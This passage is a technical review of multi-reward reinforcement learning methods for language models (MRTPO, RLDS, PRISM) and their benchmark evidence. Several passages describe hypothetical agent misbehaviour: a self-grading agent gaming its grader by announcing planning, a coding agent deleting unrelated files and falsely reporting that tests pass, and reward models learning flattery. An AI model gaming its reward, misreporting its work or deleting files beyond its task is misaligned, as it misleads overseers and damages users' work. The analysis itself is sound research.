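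Zhai and colleagues argue that the benefit grows with the number of reward terms, since a uniform advantage then gives each token more credit from unrelated terms. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark whose constraints don't appear in training. The argument is plausible, but the average gains don't support it. They are 1.2 and 0.7 points on instruction following, less than the 1.3 and 1.6 points on database queries, which have only three terms.

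The evidence for faster learning is stronger. After ten steps of tool-calling training, the 1.5B model produced the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO. One would expect this gap because the format term depends on a few tags, and a uniform advantage gives those tags only a small part of the signal. On database queries, the 7B model trained with MRTPO passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps. Each step took 10–20% longer than with GDPO, but MRTPO still reached that accuracy in less total time. The extra time per step is small because MRTPO skips any term on which all the responses in a group scored the same.

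### Which part of the method helps

Two ablations on the 7B database task separate the ingredients:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GDPO | 71.55% |
| MRTPO with each response's weights shuffled | 71.03% |
| MRTPO with one set of weights for all terms | 72.56% |
| MRTPO | 73.15% |

Shuffling the weights among the tokens removes the gain, so uneven advantages don't help unless the weights are on the right tokens. The version with shared weights removes all the blocks at once and distributes the summed advantage across tokens according to the resulting change. It achieves about 1.0 of the 1.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from finding the important tokens, and a smaller part from finding different tokens for each term. The paper gives no spread for the ablations, so the 0.6-point difference between the last two rows is weak evidence that separate weights help.

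A comparison on instruction following supports the same conclusion. *CoRT* also runs the response through the model with and without its criteria, but it removes all the criteria at once and computes a single set of weights. It did slightly worse than GRPO with both models.

Zhai and colleagues also checked whether the relevance scores fall in the right place. For many constraints, they knew which part of the response the checking program reads. With the 7B model, a required closing phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens but received 39.6% of its constraint's total relevance. If a response lacked its required quotation marks, the relevance moved to the opening token, where the first mark should have been.

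Over all the constraints that the 7B model satisfied, the part that the checker reads made up 10.1% of the tokens and received 27.6% of the relevance. Only half of each advantage is distributed by relevance, so that part gets about 19% of the term's credit, compared with 10% under GDPO. The other 81% goes to tokens that the checker never reads. Some of that credit may be appropriate, for example if those tokens contain the reasoning that led to the right answer.

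### Does a changed prediction mean responsibility?

MRTPO assumes that a token matters to a reward if the verifier's information changes the prediction there. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, explain when an assumption like this holds. Take a token $v$ that the model could write at some point in its response. Let $p_+(v)$ be its probability at that point among attempts that will succeed, and $p_-(v)$ its probability among attempts that will fail. By Bayes' rule,

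$$\frac{\text{odds of success after writing } v}{\text{odds of success before}} = \frac{p_+(v)}{p_-(v)}$$

If a token is twice as likely in successful attempts as in failed ones, choosing it doubles the odds of success. But giving the model a reference query isn't the same as giving it the information that this attempt will succeed, because the query describes only one way to succeed. For example, the reference may abbreviate a table name differently from the attempt, which would change the model's prediction there even though both abbreviations work.

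The distance also doesn't show whether the response chose correctly. Suppose the model gives two columns a probability of 50% each, and the reference query raises one of them to 100%. The distance is 0.56 whichever column the response used. If the response's query fails because of a wrong table name, a correct column gets the same extra penalty as a wrong one. This partly averages out over many rollouts, since the correct column appears more often in queries that succeed. Relevance therefore identifies the tokens where a choice matters, but the model has to learn which choice is right from the comparison between rollouts.

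Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested the assumption most directly. They located errors in three models' solutions to logic puzzles and competition mathematics, then measured whether adding information to the prompt changed predictions more at the errors than in correct passages. With a reference solution, the change at the errors ranged from 0.17 standard deviations below the level in correct passages to 0.21 above it. With a stronger model's written critique, which quoted the faulty sentence and explained the mistake, it was 0.63 to 1.20 above. They conclude that finding an error requires comparing the solution with the reference step by step, which a model doesn't do when it only predicts the next token.

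This evidence suggests that MRTPO's blocks differ in quality. The database's error message works like a critique because it names the missing table, while the reference query is more like a reference solution. But a query is short and often matches the reference piece by piece, whereas two solutions to a mathematics problem can use entirely different methods. MRTPO's good results on queries may therefore not carry over to long reasoning.

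Two other studies add to these doubts. Zhao and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, showing a model the solution changed its predictions for style words such as "so" and "wait" 5 to 13 times as much as for mathematical words. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave three Qwen3 models worked solutions to problems that they otherwise almost never solved. The models then solved 41–64% of the problems, but when asked to judge partial solutions containing an error, they recognised only 13–25.5% as wrong, so a model can evidently use a solution without noticing where an attempt departs from it.

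The damage depends on how training uses the scores. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on mathematics by adding scores based on changes in prediction directly to the advantage. Accuracy fell to between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for the outcome reward alone, and the scores separated correct solutions from wrong ones no better than chance. On biology questions, where similar scores did separate right answers from wrong ones, training on them raised accuracy by 27 to 28 points. MRTPO is less exposed to this failure because the verifier always determines the sign of each term's advantage.

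Bad relevance scores can still harm training. Nguyen and colleagues prove that positive weights averaging 1 can change the expected update, even though they preserve the total credit. In their example of two independent tokens, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 make the model learn one behaviour three times as fast as the other. If the larger weight is on the wrong token, the model learns the important behaviour at half speed.

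### Properties with no location

Some rewards, such as length, don't concern any particular part of the text, and Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving the length advantage uniform. Relevance is also spread out for the constraint on bullet points, because its checker reads most of the response. With the 7B model, the bullet lines held 89.4% of the relevance and 86.3% of the tokens, so MRTPO did almost exactly what GDPO does.

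Tone might behave the same way. If a block says that the answer should be friendly, removing it might change the predictions a little throughout the answer, which would be harmless. It would be worse if the change concentrated on a few conspicuous words, such as a greeting or a compliment, because training would then reinforce those words instead of a friendly manner. Zhai and colleagues did not test any reward of this kind.

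Honesty is harder because it depends on facts outside the text. "All tests pass" is a lie if the agent didn't run the tests. A verifier that compares the message with the agent's log could write "the agent never ran the tests", which would probably change the prediction at that sentence. Omissions are more difficult because if the coding agent doesn't mention what it left untested, no token is false, and the missing sentence could have gone in several places. Wu and colleagues had the same difficulty with missing information, so they scored it once for the whole answer.

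Xia and colleagues extend token-level credit to criteria that need a judge's opinion. They ask the model to revise an answer so that it no longer satisfies a criterion, then treat an original token as relevant if the model now gives it a probability below 10%. If the answer has a negative advantage, the method removes the penalty on those tokens or gives them a small reward. A 4B model trained this way scored 3.3 points higher on average than one trained with GRPO. The method also teaches criteria that no answer in the group satisfied, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from finding the right tokens.

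All of these methods need a verifier whose criteria can be put into words. A reward model trained on thumbs-up clicks, like the one behind GPT-4o's feedback term, produces a number without a reason. Its designers could leave the advantage uniform, or write a block such as "users liked this answer". With such a block, the credit would depend on the model's own estimate of what users like, which could well include flattery.

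## Letting the agent say which skill earned the reward: RLDS

MRTPO relies on verifiers that score each property separately. In September 2026, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues at the freelancing platform Upwork published a method called RLDS in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*. They start from a single total reward and ask the agent which of its skills earned it.

The RLDS paper gives an example from ScienceWorld, a text simulation in which an agent carries out simple science experiments. Two rollouts of the same task both score 0.4. In one, the agent fails to gather everything it needs. In the other, it gathers the right items but misreads the results. GRPO gives both rollouts the same advantage on every token, so if 0.4 is below the group's average, the second rollout's correct gathering gets the same penalty as its faulty interpretation. Anyone who reads the rollout can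 see what went wrong, and RLDS assumes that the model can identify it too, although the ordinary update uses only the score.

### How RLDS divides a reward

For each task, the designer writes a fixed list of $K$ skills with importance weights $\varphi_k$ that add up to 1. ScienceWorld has six skills, including breaking the experiment into subgoals (weight 0.20) and exploring without wasted steps (0.10). Each training step then works as follows:

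1. The model produces six rollouts of a task, and the environment gives each one a total reward $R_i$.
2. The same model reads each rollout and grades every skill from 1 (critical failure) to 5 (excellent). It also names a decisive turn for each skill. In a successful rollout, this is the earliest turn on which success depended. In a failed one, it is the earliest turn at which the skill went wrong.
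3. For up to three of the worst rollouts, the model writes a reflection on the failure and tries again from the turn it blames. It grades these retries as well, and they join the group.

RLDS splits each total in proportion to the grades. With $g_{i,k}$ as the grade for skill $k$ in rollout $i$, the skill's share is

$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

Subtracting 1 means that a skill with the lowest grade gets nothing. If every skill has the lowest grade, they share the reward equally. The advantage for a skill is its share minus the group's average share for that skill:

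$$A_{i,k} = r_{i,k} - \bar r_k$$

Finally, RLDS concentrates each skill's advantage around its decisive turn. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}+\epsilon}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \varphi_k\, A_{i,k}\, m_{i,k}(t)$$

Here $m_{i,k}$ is a bell curve centred on the decisive turn, with a standard deviation of one turn, scaled to average 1 over the rollout's tokens. If all turns are equally long, about 99% of a skill's credit falls within two turns of the decisive one. $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ is the standard deviation across the batch of the rollouts' weighted sums $\sum_k \varphi_k A_{i,k}$.

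### Two rollouts and two skills

Suppose that the two rollouts with a reward of 0.4 are the whole group, and that the model grades them like this:

| Rollout | Skill | Grade | Share | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, items missing | gathering | 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1, items missing | interpretation | 4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2, results misread | gathering | 4 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2, results misread | interpretation | 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

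GRPO would provide no training signal from this group, because the two totals are equal. Suppose rollout 2 has six turns of equal length, turn 2 determined the gathering score, turn 5 determined the interpretation score, and both skills have a weight of 0.5. The six turns then get advantages of +0.08, +0.13, +0.06, −0.06, −0.13 and −0.08 before division by $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$. These add up to zero, but training now encourages the gathering in turn 2 and discourages the misreading in turn 5.

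### Equal weights give back the ordinary advantage

The timing does all the work in this example. Each rollout's shares add up to $R_i$, so the average shares add up to the group's average reward $\bar R$. With equal weights of $1/K$, the weighted sum of the skill advantages is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_{i,k} = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_k r_{i,k} - \sum_k \bar r_k\Big) = \frac{1}{K}\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

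This is GRPO's unnormalised advantage divided by $K$, and dividing by $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ cancels the $K$. If RLDS spread this sum evenly over the tokens, the grades would have no effect. Any benefit from splitting the reward must therefore come from unequal weights or from where the reward is placed in time.

Unequal weights have an odd effect. Let $p_{i,k}$ be the fraction of the reward that goes to skill $k$. Then

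$$\sum_k \varphi_k\, r_{i,k} = R_i \sum_k \varphi_k\, p_{i,k}$$

so each reward is multiplied by an average of the importance weights. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, the weights range from 0.10 for staying inside the grid to 0.35 for planning a path. Two rollouts can both reach the goal, and one can count 3.5 times as much as the other because the model credited planning. In ScienceWorld, a perfect rollout credited entirely to efficient exploration would count as 0.10, while a rollout with a reward of 0.6 credited entirely to subgoals would count as 0.12. Real grades will rarely be this extreme, but any difference of this kind pulls training away from the reward the designer chose.

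Placement in time is the better justification, and the paper's practical advice fits it. Terzolo and colleagues recommend skills that correspond to stages of the task, such as planning a search and later grounding the answer in evidence. General skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use" tended to have the same decisive turns, which they call "scalar broadcast in disguise". They needed several attempts to find a good list of skills for each environment.

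### What a biased grader could still do

The model that acts also grades itself, so it could learn to inflate its grades. RLDS guards against this by using the grades only to divide the reward, never to increase it. Grading everything 5 produces the same shares as grading everything 2. The training loss also has no term that directly rewards high grades.

The unequal weights leave a loophole, though. A rollout counts for more if the grader credits the important skills, so training favours rollouts that get the grader to credit them. In FrozenLake, for example, an agent might announce on every turn that it is planning its path. It could do this without intending to deceive, because the update would reinforce whatever happened to attract the credit.

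A grader can also pick the wrong turn, and the mistake wouldn't show in the total reward. Terzolo and colleagues don't report checking the grades or turns against an independent judge. Their model has 4 billion parameters, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that small models reliably find their own errors.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) uses a stricter rule than RLDS. The environment's reward determines whether a rollout gets credit or blame, and a copy of the model with extra information sets only how much each token gets. This method reached higher accuracy than GRPO and avoided the late collapse of a method that only trained the model to match that copy's predictions. RLDS is designed to let the grader change the sign of the credit for individual skills, as in the two-rollout example, but this also means a bad grade can do more harm.

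Even accurate grades can mislead, because each rollout's fixed total reward is split among the skills. Suppose one rollout earns 1 with grades of 5 and 5, and another earns 0.6 with grades of 5 and 1. The shares are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0), so the flawless rollout gets −0.05 on the first skill (0.5 minus the mean of 0.55). It handled that skill just as well as the other rollout did, but its reward was split between two successes.

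The coding agent from the earlier example shows what RLDS can and can't recover. Assume that the grader sees only the totals and the rollouts, and gives 5 for each success and 1 for each failure:

| Rollout | Total | Fixing the bug | Honest report | Leaving other files alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
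| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In rollout 1, the delete command, which GRPO and GDPO both made more likely, would now get a negative advantage, provided that the decisive turns are correct and far enough apart. But rollout 4 still gets a penalty for its handling of other files even though it deleted nothing, because its total reward is zero and there is nothing to divide between the skills. In FrozenLake, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the grades of a failed rollout have no effect and only its decisive turns matter. A negative total would be worse, because the formula would give the best-graded skill the largest share of the loss.

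### Four benchmarks

Terzolo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks, once with GRPO and once with RLDS. To keep the amount of generated text similar, they used groups of ten rollouts for GRPO (eight for DeepResearch) and six rollouts with up to three retries for RLDS.

| Benchmark | Task | Turn limit | Skills | Gain relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | simulated science experiments | 30 | 6 | 26.7% ± 4.8% |
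| FrozenLake | crossing a grid with hidden rules | 10 | 5 | 11.7% ± 3.8% |
| HotpotQA | questions that need several searches | 5 | 4 | 1.9% ± 5.1% |
| DeepResearch | research reports with cited sources | 10 | 5 | 0.7% ± 1.7% |

The gains were 11.5 points on ScienceWorld (95% interval 9.8 to 13.3) and 9.8 points on FrozenLake (7.0 to 12.8). The other two gains were within the noise. The intervals come from resampling the validation tasks, so they show how much the scores depend on which tasks were chosen. They don't cover variation between training runs, which was often two to five points in the GDPO experiments described earlier. Gains of about ten points probably exceed that variation, but repeated runs would be needed to confirm this.

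These figures also don't isolate the effect of dividing the reward, because RLDS changes GRPO in two other ways. It adds retries, and it trains the model to produce the successful retries without seeing the reflection. The fairer comparison is with a reflect-and-retry baseline that has both additions but uses GRPO's ordinary advantages. Terzolo and colleagues trained this baseline but only plotted its scores, without giving numbers, and their headline gains are all relative to plain GRPO.

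In FrozenLake, for example, the grid marks holes with the letter C, but nobody tells the agent what the letters mean. In the example the paper prints, the agent steps onto a C and falls in, and the reflection then adds the missing rule for the retry. Training on a successful retry can teach the model this rule no matter how the reward is divided. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) found that even telling the model only whether its answer was correct led to some successful corrections on problems that models trained with reinforcement learning kept failing.

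Another reason DeepResearch is a weak test of separating rewards is that its reward is already a weighted sum of four terms, with 0.7 for a judge's rubric score and 0.1 each for citations, format and use of the search tools. RLDS adds these up, then has the model divide the total among a different set of skills. GDPO or MRTPO could have used the original terms.

RLDS took 2.4 times as long per training step as GRPO on FrozenLake and 2.3 times as long on HotpotQA. On ScienceWorld it was 11% faster, because retries start partway through a long rollout and so skip much of it. Both methods trained for the same number of steps in the comparison, so on FrozenLake GRPO could have trained for more than twice as many steps in the time RLDS took.

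### Do the diagnostics predict the gains?

Terzolo and colleagues argue that RLDS helps when skills vary within a group of rollouts and matter at different times. They tracked three measures during training:

- **Sign disagreement:** how often a rollout has positive advantages on some skills and negative ones on others.
- **Correlation with GRPO:** how closely the weighted sum of the skill advantages follows GRPO's advantage.
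- **Spread over tokens:** how much the advantage varies within a rollout.

Sign disagreement stayed high on ScienceWorld, which had the largest gain. The decisive turns there were also well spread out, from around turn 2 for setting subgoals to turns 11–13 for sequencing actions, tracking changes and scientific reasoning. On HotpotQA and DeepResearch, the skills soon varied little, and RLDS behaved much like GRPO.

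This fits the theory, but the measures are less informative than they look. A rollout's skill advantages always add up to $R_i - \bar R$, so if its reward is exactly average, they must have mixed signs unless they are all zero. Random grades would also cause plenty of disagreement. The correlation has a similar weakness. With equal weights it would be 1, apart from differences in normalisation, so a value nearer 0.6 mostly reflects the unequal weights, though Terzolo and colleagues take it as evidence of useful reweighting. The spread over tokens is above zero whenever the bell curves have different centres, whether or not the grader chose the right turns.

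Four tasks are also too few to establish that disagreement predicts the gains, especially since the tasks differ in length, reward and number of skills. A better test would measure disagreement early in training on new tasks and forecast the gains before seeing them. Training with the grades and decisive turns shuffled would be an even more direct test. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled MRTPO's weights, its gain disappeared.

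### The information-bottleneck argument

Terzolo and colleagues motivate RLDS with a position paper by co-author Andrew Rabinovich, *Reinforcement learning with world model feedback* (2026). They report that it argues that a scalar reward is an information bottleneck on tasks with several dimensions, and that training has to represent those dimensions explicitly.

*STRIDE* (2026), a paper on giving models feedback in words, argues more generally that a verifier reduces a long chain of reasoning to one number, so chains with quite different errors can get the same score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. One review calls a response redundant but correct, another calls a response compact but full of typos, and both might become a reward of 0.8.

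For a pass-or-fail reward, the size of the bottleneck is easy to calculate. If the agent passes with probability $p$, each result carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when half the attempts pass but only 0.08 bits when 1% do, which is one reason hard tasks are so slow to learn.

A reward with more possible values can carry more information. For example, a whole number from 0 to 1,023 could encode ten yes-or-no verdicts. But GRPO would use that number only as a multiplier, so the bottleneck is partly in the algorithm.

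The argument is strongest when rollouts are hard to collect or successes are rare, because enough varied rollouts can recover much of the information lost in a single total. The grades in RLDS add the model's own understanding of the task, which may be wrong, but no new information from the environment.

### Feedback in words compared with a bare score

Several experiments have compared richer feedback with a plain reward:

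- Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a large model write critiques of a smaller model's answers. The smaller model then revised them. One version of the training taught it to give the revised answer straight away, and another taught it to predict the critique.
- Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used self-distillation, described in the previous section, with feedback such as an error message in the prompt. Tokens that the feedback made more likely got a positive advantage, and tokens that it made less likely got a negative one.
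- Luo and colleagues trained a model to write responses that match a given review. When they used the model, they asked for a response that would earn a good review.

| Test | GRPO | With feedback in words |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Song and colleagues) | 37.3% | 80.2% and 88.0% |
| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problems (Song and colleagues) | 52.6% | 54.8% and 56.7% |
| Programming contests (Hübotter and colleagues) | 41.2% | 48.8% |
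| Mathematics, average of five tests (Luo and colleagues) | 38.4% | 38.7% |

The huge gain on logic puzzles is partly due to a strong teacher, because the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner 8 billion. But the content of the critiques also mattered, since the method that learns from revised answers did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. How training used the critiques mattered too. When the model simply saw the critique before its second attempt and was trained with GRPO on both attempts, its first answers to the puzzles were correct 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than without critiques.

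Hübotter and colleagues test more cleanly whether the text of the feedback helps. When the extra prompt contained only a correct solution that the model had found itself, the trained model solved 42.6% of the programming problems. Adding the program's error output raised this to 48.3%. When they averaged the token advantages into one number per answer, so that every token got the same credit, the model still beat GRPO. Rich feedback can therefore help even without finer credit assignment, although the version that assigned credit within the answer did better.

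Their method depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. It helped larger models most, and did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. RLDS relies on a similar ability to look back over an attempt, so it might also work better with stronger models, but Terzolo and colleagues tested only one size.

The near-tie in the last row is the most discouraging result. The same model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the reviews and gave the scores for GRPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of using words, which brought almost no gain in accuracy. Asking for reviews that praised concise answers also brought back a familiar problem, as responses shrank and training became unstable until the researchers removed that kind of praise. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes a further risk that models trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong ones.

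### Checklists compared with an overall score

Feedback can also be a checklist, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn one into a reward. A judge model can check each criterion separately, and a program then adds up the weighted results, or the judge can read the whole list and give one overall score. Both methods produce a scalar, but only the first records a score for each criterion.

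The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares them in training a medical model. These are its scores on two versions of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, after 200 steps:

| Reward | Hard | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional | Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria, added up | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall score | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

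Adding up the criteria gave higher raw scores but made the final answers about twice as long. The report suggests that extra detail eventually stops raising the judge's overall score, whereas a sum keeps rising with each criterion met. The report's team chose the overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a related weakness of sums: a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the points by meeting easier ones. It recommends grouping criteria so that a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group.

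Itemised scores can also be kept separate instead of being summed. *RubricEM* (2026) divides a research task into stages, has a judge score each stage, and calculates a separate advantage for each stage's tokens. A stage also gets some credit for the later work it makes possible. Unlike the grades in RLDS, the judge's scores affect the size of the reward, so a generous judge can raise it. The paper proves that this kind of credit is closer to the ideal than credit from a single final score if the information it adds outweighs the judge's accumulated errors.

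## Training a separate policy for each reward term: PRISM

GDPO, MRTPO and RLDS calculate separate advantages and then add them to update one policy. In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues proposed PRISM in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. PRISM trains a separate policy for each reward term and combines the policies' predictions each time it chooses a token.

Liang and colleagues give two objections to adding rewards together. First, reward terms differ in scale and calibration, so weighting them is an unreliable way to set a trade-off. Second, terms that share one training signal conflict within the same parameter update, and the resulting compromise falls short on every term. They call this shortfall the multi-reward alignment tax. They argue that both objections also apply to adding normalised advantages, as GDPO does.

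There is some evidence that goals compete in this way. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) followed a model trained on several capabilities at once and estimated, at successive checkpoints, which change to the parameters would improve each capability. Some of these changes repeatedly pointed in opposing directions. This is only indirect evidence about reward terms, because the conflicts were between different capabilities rather than between several scores for the same response.

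### One network with several prefixes

Training a full model for every term would take a lot of compute, so PRISM uses one language model and a set of learned prefixes, which are vectors fed into the model with the prompt, like extra tokens. With the prefix for term $k$, the model acts as the positive policy for that term. One more prefix turns it into a negative policy, which learns to write bad responses so that PRISM can steer away from them. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) had already paired a positive and a negative policy for a single reward.

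At each position, the model reads the text so far once with each prefix. PRISM then combines the resulting next-token scores, called logits:

$$z^\star = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

Here $z_k^+$ is the score from the positive policy for term $k$, $z^-$ is the score from the negative policy, and $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Because logits are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, adding them means multiplying probabilities:

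$$\pi^\star \propto \frac{\prod_k (\pi_k^+)^{\alpha_k}}{(\pi^-)^\gamma}$$

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the coding agent has just edited a file and must choose its next word. One positive policy was trained to fix the bug but has also learned to delete files afterwards. The other was trained to leave unrelated files alone.

| Next word | Fix policy | Care policy | Negative policy | Mixture, $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=0.05$ | $\gamma=0.5$ |
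|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 25% | 23% | 10% |
| test | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 55% | 58% | 80% |
| finish | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20% | 18% | 10% |

In the last column, both positive weights are 0.75. "Delete" then scores $0.5^{0.75} \times 0.1^{0.75} / 0.6^{0.5} = 0.137$, "test" scores 1.084 and "finish" scores 0.132. Dividing each score by the sum of the three gives the percentages. The paper reports using the middle setting, $\gamma = 0.05$, and at that weight the negative policy has little effect.

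The same mixture generates the training rollouts, so its weights influence which rollouts the policies learn from. But the weights don't appear in any single policy's training loss, so a designer can change them afterwards without retraining.

### The same target as a weighted sum

In theory, mixing policies and mixing rewards lead to the same place. Suppose each policy is the best possible one for its own score, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$. The positive policy for term $k$ is then proportional to $\mu\, e^{\eta R_k}$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly reward counts. The negative policy is proportional to $\mu\, e^{\eta \psi}$, where $\psi$ is a score for failure. Putting these into the formula gives

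$$\pi^\star \propto \mu \exp\Big(\eta\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma \psi\Big]\Big)$$

This is also the best policy for an ordinary combined reward, $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\psi$, so PRISM still has the limits of a scalar reward. Any advantage must come from easier learning, the adjustable weights, or the failure score, which a designer could also add to a scalar reward.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested the theory in *PoEM* by training small language models on single rewards, mixing their predictions, and comparing the mixtures with models trained on the sums of those rewards. With rewards for correct mathematics and for response length, each mixture was within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of the model trained on the sum, and within 15 tokens of its average length. When the rewards came from learned reward models, the mixtures achieved 78% to 108% of the gain in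 reward from training on the sum. Overall, a mixture matched the reward of the model trained on the sum about as well as a second training run did.

If separately trained policies usually reach the same result as training on the sum, there was little alignment tax to avoid, at least in these tests. Hamidieh and colleagues also point out that mixing token by token only approximates mixing whole responses, a limitation PRISM shares.

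PRISM doesn't fully separate learning either. Every positive policy updates its own prefix and also the shared network, so conflicting gradients still meet there.

### One policy for all failures

PRISM trains a separate policy for each desirable behaviour but a single negative policy for all undesirable behaviour, because Liang and colleagues hold that failures "need not be attributed to individual rewards". Updates to the negative policy change only its prefix, so that the shared network doesn't learn the bad behaviour.

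The training signals are

$$\tilde A_k^+ = \sigma(\hat A_k) - c, \qquad \tilde A^- = c - \Big(\prod_{k=1}^N \sigma(\hat A_k)\Big)^{1/N}$$

where $\hat A_k$ is the group-normalised advantage on term $k$, $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and $c$ is a constant. The negative signal is meant to be large whenever any one term is low. Take two terms, advantages of +1 or −1, and $c = 0.5$. The signal is −0.23 if both terms succeed, +0.06 if one fails and +0.23 if both fail. A single failure does register, but only a quarter as strongly as two.

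The pooled signal does not identify the behaviour that lost the points, although most of the methods above are based on the assumption that training has to. For example, rollout 1 in the coding agent's original group contains the deletion. With $c = 0.5$, its negative signal is +0.07 on every token, so the negative policy learns to imitate the fix and the honest report along with the deletion.

The positive policies record which term failed. For rollout 1, the policy for leaving other files alone gets −0.35, and the other two get +0.23 each. But each signal applies to the whole rollout, so with equal weights they still reinforce the delete command on balance. A negative policy with a weight of 0.05 is too weak to reverse that. Separate policies therefore need a link between terms and tokens, just as separate advantages do.

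Pooling has a better defence than the paper gives it. If term $k$ had its own negative policy, trained to minimise $R_k$, that policy would ideally be proportional to $\mu\, e^{-\eta R_k}$, and dividing by it would have the same effect as raising $\alpha_k$. Similarly, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, found that giving a negative weight to a model trained for safety made the mixture steadily more harmful, although nobody had trained an unsafe model. A negative policy for each term may therefore mostly repeat what the positive policies have learned, whereas the pooled one adds a penalty for failing on any term.

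Pooling still has drawbacks. A designer worried about deletions can't raise the penalty for deletions alone. Avoiding some failures can also lead to others. Refusing a borderline request may count as unhelpful, and answering it may count as unsafe. A pooled policy could learn both responses, so subtracting it would favour neither.

The paper's ablations, on tool calling with a 3B model, don't settle the matter:

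| Version | Correct format | Strict accuracy | Benchmark's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 95.2% | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| No negative policy | 94.9% | 34.8% | 52.8% |
| Negative policy trained on the average advantage | 93.3% | 33.9% | 53.1% |
| Negative policy trained on the highest advantage | 95.0% | 33.7% | 52.4% |
| One positive policy for all terms | 94.0% | 34.4% | 52.6% |

Removing the negative policy lowers scores by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Two other pooling methods had lower strict accuracy than using no negative policy. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences of this size could be noise.

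PRISM does not include a version with a separate negative policy for each term, which is needed to test the claim. A fair test would keep the total negative weight the same, use several random seeds, and include terms whose failures call for opposite corrections. Researchers would count each kind of failure separately and check whether the good parts of partly failed responses become rarer. If separate negative policies reduced particular failures without extra losses elsewhere, attribution would matter for bad behaviour too, but if they made no difference, one negative policy would be enough.

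### A lead of 17.8 points, and one of 0.6

For science questions, Liang and colleagues trained three small models with one reward for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. They tested the models on ScienceQA and on the much harder GPQA. The overall score averages correct format, accuracy and the share of responses with both. These are averages over the two tests:

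| Model | Strongest baseline | Format: baseline | PRISM | Accuracy: baseline | PRISM | Reported overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | GDPO | 53.4% | 88.3% | 48.1% | 51.5% | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 88.2% | 93.7% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO on the sum | 93.9% | 93.6% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 0.6 |

The 8.0-point lead appears to be a mistake. It depends on a GPQA average of 58.45, but the three figures behind that average have a mean of 47.62. With the corrected average, the lead is about 2.6 points.

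Most of the 17.8 points come from better formatting. The DeepSeek model never produced the required tags before training. After training, it produced them on GPQA 81% of the time with PRISM and only 26% with GDPO. Accuracy rose much less. The 3B model already produced the correct format almost every time with the baselines, so PRISM had little room to improve it. PRISM led by 2.0 points in GPQA accuracy on that model, or nine questions out of 448, but the model was still less accurate than before training.

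This pattern suggests that PRISM helps when one term is hard to start learning, but it doesn't show that separate policies are better in general. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in tool calling. A 1.5B model trained with GDPO followed the format in 8.8% of test cases, while a 3B model did so in 97.5%. The paper's explanation is that in most groups every response from the smaller model failed the format check, so the format term gave no signal, and the accuracy term outweighed the format signal from the few other groups.

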